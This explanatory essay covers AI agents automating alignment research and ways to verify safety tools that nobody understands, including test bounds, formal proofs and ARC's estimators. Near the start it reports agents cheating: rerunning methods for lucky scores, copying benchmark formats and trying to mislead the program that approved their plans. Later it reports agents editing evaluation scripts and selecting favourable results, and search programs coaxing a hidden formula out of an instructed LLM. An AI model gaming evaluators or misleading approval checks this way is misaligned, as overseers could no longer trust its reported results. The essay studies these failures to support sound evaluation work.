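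In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran a method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these attempts produced a selected method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

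### Can people follow the winning methods?

Chen and colleagues made each agent write a short paper before training that described its method and explained why it should work. One monitor checked the paper against the code and rejected any important difference. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, so it couldn't invent a reason to fit the score, but the stated reason is still only a prediction.

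The winning method for deception came with such a reason. The small model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but may answer Sydney if the prompt includes a document with that error. The agent trained it on pairs of prompts that differed only in one statement, which was true in one prompt and false in the other. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. According to the agent's paper, the model must then learn to respond to truth, because a habit of contradicting every document would fail on the true statement in each pair. Someone could test this by removing the true statements from training and checking whether the model contradicts documents too often. The best human idea for deception used the same main mechanism, training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure.

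For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by restricting what the agents could try. The unrestricted agents closed 26.4% of the distance to a perfect score. Agents limited to ordinary training on example answers closed 4.5%. Allowing the model to learn from the full probabilities of a teacher version of itself raised this to 18.7%. The best unrestricted method also altered the teacher's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. Each figure comes from a single search, but these comparisons are better evidence of why the method works than the agent's own explanation.

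In the weak-to-strong study, one of the best methods had a PGR of 0.93. It trains 16 students, mostly on examples where the weak teacher agrees with a signal found in the strong model's internal activity. It then makes random changes to each student's weights and favours changes that make the student's choices more confident and more consistent when the two replies are swapped. A consistent student scores |2p − 1|, where p is the probability it gives to one reply, averaged over both orders.

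This reward doesn't use labels, so a student that is consistently wrong gets the same reward as one that is consistently right. The step presumably works by strengthening preferences that are already mostly correct. If so, it should lower accuracy on any type of question where the student starts out mostly wrong. A reader can predict this from the pseudocode without knowing which questions those are.

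Wen and colleagues call most of the methods intuitive and simple, but describe one, Overlap Density, as "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the way the strong model groups similar examples. This makes sense because a label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be wrong. The method also prefers examples on which the weak teacher is about 89% confident, on the theory that higher confidence signals a shortcut and lower confidence signals noise. The theory doesn't explain why the best value should be 89%.

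The two studies differ on whether methods keep getting more complicated. In the weak-to-strong study, complexity rose early and then levelled off while the score continued to improve, and the agents often removed parts that didn't help. In the study of alignment failures, an LLM's complexity ratings for all ten failures rose throughout the search. More complex methods scored higher overall, but the link weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a search. This resembles bloat in genetic programming, although the LLM rated the methods' written descriptions, not their code.

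People can still follow these methods, perhaps partly because the agents stay close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used the same basic approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another LLM rated as surprising, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy. They did not report whether the more surprising methods were harder for people to understand.

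Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing their own would have. They expect this to change if agents optimise only for results, and say science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training the agents to produce legible work, as OpenAI did with prover-verifier games on problems with known answers.

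## Checking a tool that nobody understands

People could still follow the training methods that agents found in Anthropic's studies. If later searches produce safety tools that nobody can follow, people will need ways of checking them that don't depend on understanding. The main ones are:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | A limit on how often the tool fails on similar cases | Other kinds of input, and luck if the same test helped to choose the tool |
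| Freshly generated cases | The same limit, with no risk that the search has seen the answers | Whether the generated cases resemble real ones |
| Checking each answer | That a particular answer is right | Questions whose answers nobody can check |
| Proved error bound | That the error stays below a stated size throughout a stated range | Inputs outside the range |
| Formal proof | That an exactly stated claim is true | Whether it is the claim people care about |

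### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a tool makes no errors in n independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tool passes 3,000 tests without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. A tool that fails once in every 1,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time, so the tests can't establish a lower rate with the same confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without an error.

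The bound also assumes that nobody used these tests to choose the tool. Suppose a search produces 100 tools that each fail once in 1,000 cases. About five of them will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and the search will pick one of those. Allowing for 100 candidates raises the bound to ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n, which is about one in 400 here. Even that bound is too low if the search used the scores to write new candidates. A final test on new cases restores the original bound, as long as the search never uses the results.

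However, a tool can pass any number of tests on one kind of input and still fail on another. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, while leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 4, 9 and 16. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but when the researchers ran one of them on every size, its results for the other sizes were inconsistent.

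Larger problems can also differ from smaller ones. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) used LLM agents to search for faster solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. One metric predicted how much computation a solver would need at 2,000 variables by fitting curves to its results on the sizes tested. The solver it ranked second out of 414 had never run on more than 320 variables, yet it ranked above one that had solved most problems with 1,810.

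A combination of 42 metrics ranked the less-tested solver 172nd. One search that used only the single metric still found the fastest solver in the study, but another never got past 640 variables.

A 3-SAT solver can be useful even if nobody understands it, because anyone can substitute its answer into the conditions and see whether they hold. (If the solver finds no answer, one may still exist.) Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results can also be checked without understanding how they were found. Georgiev and colleagues found the evolved search programs hard to interpret, but they could study and check the objects that the programs found. Prover-verifier training aims to make written solutions checkable too. But an estimator returns only a number, and checking it usually means estimating the same quantity again by another method.

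### Proving that the error stays small

A proof can cover inputs that nobody tests. *AutoNumerics-Zero* (2023) describes a search for short programs that calculate functions such as the exponential. The search scored each program on a sample of inputs. The researchers then proved limits on the errors of the most important programs using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers.

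For x between 0 and 1, the largest value of x − x² is 0.25. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is true but not very useful. Cutting the range in half and taking the larger of the two limits lowers the limit to 0.75. With ten equal pieces the limit is 0.35, and with 100 it is 0.26. Each limit holds for every number in the range, and finding it doesn't require insight into the function.

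This works well for functions with one input. A network in Phase 1 of ARC's contest had 256 inputs, and cutting the range of each one in half once would give 2²⁵⁶ pieces, or about 10⁷⁷. An estimator has far more inputs, because it takes in the whole network, with about two million weights. A proof about an estimator therefore has to use the structure of the calculation, as the proof for cumulant propagation does.

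### How searches exploit the evaluator

A search loop can run thousands of programs against the same evaluator, so it is likely to find any mistake in the evaluator that raises the score. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found such mistakes in mathematics, though it was otherwise very successful there. Of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, it improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

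Georgiev and colleagues describe one weakness that arises when a condition should hold everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all 11 points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. If negative values raise the score, a search will tend to find functions that are negative only where the evaluator doesn't check.

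Numerical integration failed in a similar way on the first problem that the researchers attempted. The goal was to find a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always produced one so irregular that the evaluator's approximate integrals gave an impossibly high score. Few safety metrics have a proved maximum that would expose a false score like this. Two leading entries in ARC's contest later vanished, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether they were genuine.

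Georgiev and colleagues did not return to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. When such a function is shifted past a copy of itself, the overlap changes linearly between shifts of a whole number of steps. An evaluator can therefore calculate the minimum exactly by checking only those shifts.

The researchers made other evaluators safer with exact arithmetic. In one problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes sign. A fast evaluator using ordinary decimals was unreliable, so they also wrote a slower one that stored numbers as exact fractions.

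A search can also use fast arithmetic throughout if an exact check follows. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. Later work has improved on that limit, but the checking method is still useful. The researchers rounded the final solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a slightly higher or lower fraction, whichever was safe. The certified result therefore doesn't depend on any rounding errors that the search may have exploited.

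Safe rounding can make a result look slightly worse. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest solid object that fits through a corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the volume of its best object as 1.84, but the evaluator guarantees only 1.81 because it counts just the small cells that stay inside the corridor throughout.

A tolerance for small errors can be another loophole. *math discovery at scale*, a copy of a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, mentions a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A polygon with several corners almost on top of one another can pass such a test without solving the problem.

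Evaluators that contain an LLM have different weaknesses. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that could question a cheap LLM about a hidden mathematical function. The LLM had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain questions led it to repeat the formula. The best programs got the formula this way as quickly as possible. Georgiev and colleagues closed the loophole by allowing the LLM to answer only "yes" or "no" and treating anything else as "yes". However, the cheap LLM often answered wrongly, which made the scores noisy.

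More precise arithmetic doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves the mathematician to design a score that reflects the intended problem. Agents may also change the evaluator. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes edited the evaluation scripts or selected favourable results.

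Surprising scores can come from researchers' own mistakes as well as from loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants make an inequality about polynomials true. They expected AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other constants, but it did not rule out some of them. The score alone could not show whether the search or their own analysis was at fault. When they examined the polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked the condition that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician later proved the two inequalities that these results suggested.

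### Proofs that came before the explanation

One of AlphaEvolve's results went all the way from a pattern to a formal proof. The task was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction, on a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side and arithmetic that wraps around at p. AlphaEvolve found a construction for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, derived a formula for its size:

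$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18.$$

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points, which a person can confirm by listing them. Georgiev and colleagues gained some confidence in such formulas by comparing them with the actual sizes for several primes. To be certain, they had another system, AlphaProof, write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This didn't work in four dimensions because there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof. The researchers checked the proof by hand instead. The proof also connected the construction to elliptic curves, which explains the unusual size of one of the error terms.

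The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much clearer example of certainty without understanding. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a function, ζ(s), equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's LLM Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

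Other people established within a day that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four requirements: the Lean statement must express the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

Several independently written programs checked the last point. Two come with proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Another took 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months.

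A human still has to check the first requirement, but the statement is short: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, the real part of s is ½. Experts had already examined this statement, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library.

Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis, which has its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, only a strict inequality excludes zeros that exist elsewhere, so replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false.

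People and LLMs have begun to explain the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 claims in more familiar terms, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

In a separate project, the GitHub user lsernau published *grh-lean*, a version of the proof that is more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks confirmed this version too. It would still fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page, and a shorter proof doesn't necessarily show which ideas make it work.

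*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the argument into 14 components. It marks which steps a computer has checked separately, such as the step from an estimate about primes to the hypothesis. A reader can study that step and rely on the computer for the estimate.

A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

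Some machine-found results are easy to check but hard to explain. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a certain measure of how it stretches space is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the LLM Fable had disproved this in three or more dimensions. One can check a counterexample by calculating this measure and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

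Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify, but a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample was already known to be correct, so Tao's digestion helped people understand it without making them more confident in it.

### What a proof about a safety tool could say

A theorem has an exact statement, so a computer can determine whether a proof establishes it. Some claims about safety tools are equally exact, such as the claim that a model's printed equation and its actual predictions never differ by more than 0.01 for inputs in a given range. RidgeRFResid, the regression model with the hidden forest, would probably fail this test. Another exact claim is how large an estimator's average error is over random networks, and ARC's researchers have proved a result of this kind for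 some networks.

It is much harder to state exactly that a probe detects deception, or that a training method makes a model honest. Nobody has a formula for deception or for the conversations a model will have. A proof could show that a tool agrees with some program that labels outputs as deceptive, but someone would still have to judge whether the labels are right. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the same limit for research agents in general. A reliable evaluator can provide strong evidence, but some fields don't have one.

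### Does anyone have to understand the tool?

ARC wants algorithms that use a network's weights to answer concrete questions about it. It doesn't require a person to understand the network in any stronger sense, and it thinks this would be enough to solve alignment. The argument has three premises:

1. To make an AI system safe, people need answers to concrete questions, such as how often it would cause a catastrophe.
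2. An algorithm can calculate these answers from the weights, even if no person can follow what the network is doing.
3. People can have good reasons to trust the algorithm's answers.

The first premise requires someone to turn "catastrophe" into an exact question, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it has recently spent little time on the related problem of what AI systems should be aligned to. One of its researchers hopes to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but says nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture. The second premise holds for some random networks but has not been proven for trained networks of any size.

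The third premise is the hardest to defend for rare events. ARC responds with its rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones. Its researcher illustrates the rule with the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value.

The mechanistic estimator treats the values as independent coin flips. If 60 of 100 tested numbers have the value +1 and the other 40 have −1, it counts only the surplus of 20 and returns 20/2³⁰, or almost zero, whereas sampling would give 0.2.

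This estimator does well only if its assumption is close enough to the truth, and the researcher says a similar one could perform terribly. ARC would blame such a failure on an incomplete explanation of the structure. In this example, the Riemann hypothesis supports the assumption by implying that the total of these values over long ranges grows hardly faster than a total of coin flips would, though it doesn't show that the values are independent. Nobody has comparable mathematical support for assumptions about a large trained network.

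ARC's argument therefore removes the need to understand the network, but people may still need to understand the estimator. The main reason to trust cumulant propagation on cases that nobody can check is that people can read its derivation. If a search found an estimator that scored better but had no derivation, people would lack this reason to trust it.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Other researchers share this view. Rudin's case also has three main premises:

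1. People need to see how a model reaches its results so that they can catch serious mistakes.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the original unnecessary.
3. An interpretable model is often about as accurate.

In the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at noticing its mistakes, which complicates the first premise. But the model's designers used those weights to find a flaw, so seeing the weights can help people who look for problems. The regression models that printed one equation and predicted with another illustrate the second premise.

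Rudin made the third claim mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as medical or criminal records. The claim can also hold elsewhere, since the simple packing rule did at least as well as the evolved ones. But nobody has an interpretable replacement for a large language model. Rudin's view, if applied to safety tools, would require the tool to be readable even though the network it examines remains opaque.

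Suppose a model misbehaves once in a billion conversations. One estimator correctly returns one in a billion, while another returns zero for anything that rare. They could score equally well on every benchmark of more common events, and telling them apart by sampling would take billions of conversations. Someone who understood how the second estimator worked could spot the problem without sampling any conversations.

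Researchers could instead plant rare behaviour in a network. If the network misbehaves only when 30 random input bits match a secret pattern, the true rate is exactly one in 2³⁰, so an evaluator could score estimates against it. However, a search that used such networks might produce a tool that finds only patterns planted in this way, just as AlphaEvolve's tiling program was reliable only for perfect squares.

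Researchers can also check whether an estimator's answers are consistent. The chance that an output exceeds 4 can't be higher than the chance that it exceeds 3. If someone splits the inputs into two equally likely groups, the average of the estimates for the two groups should equal the estimate for all the inputs. Failing either test proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but an estimator that returns zero for every rare event passes both.

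Readable tools have a different advantage. If a monitor blocks any command that would delete more than 100 files, a reader can tell what it will do in a situation that has never occurred. Test records can't show this as directly. But the reader can't tell from the rule whether a real catastrophe would involve deleting files. Judging that requires knowledge of the AI system and its surroundings, and a simple rule can rest on wrong assumptions about both.

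People could use an estimator without understanding it if a formal proof covered the network they were using it on. ARC's proofs cover the average error over networks with random weights. To apply a similar proof to a trained network, someone would have to describe a class of networks in which the trained one is typical. A computer could check the proof for that class, but people would still need a reason to believe the network belongs in it.
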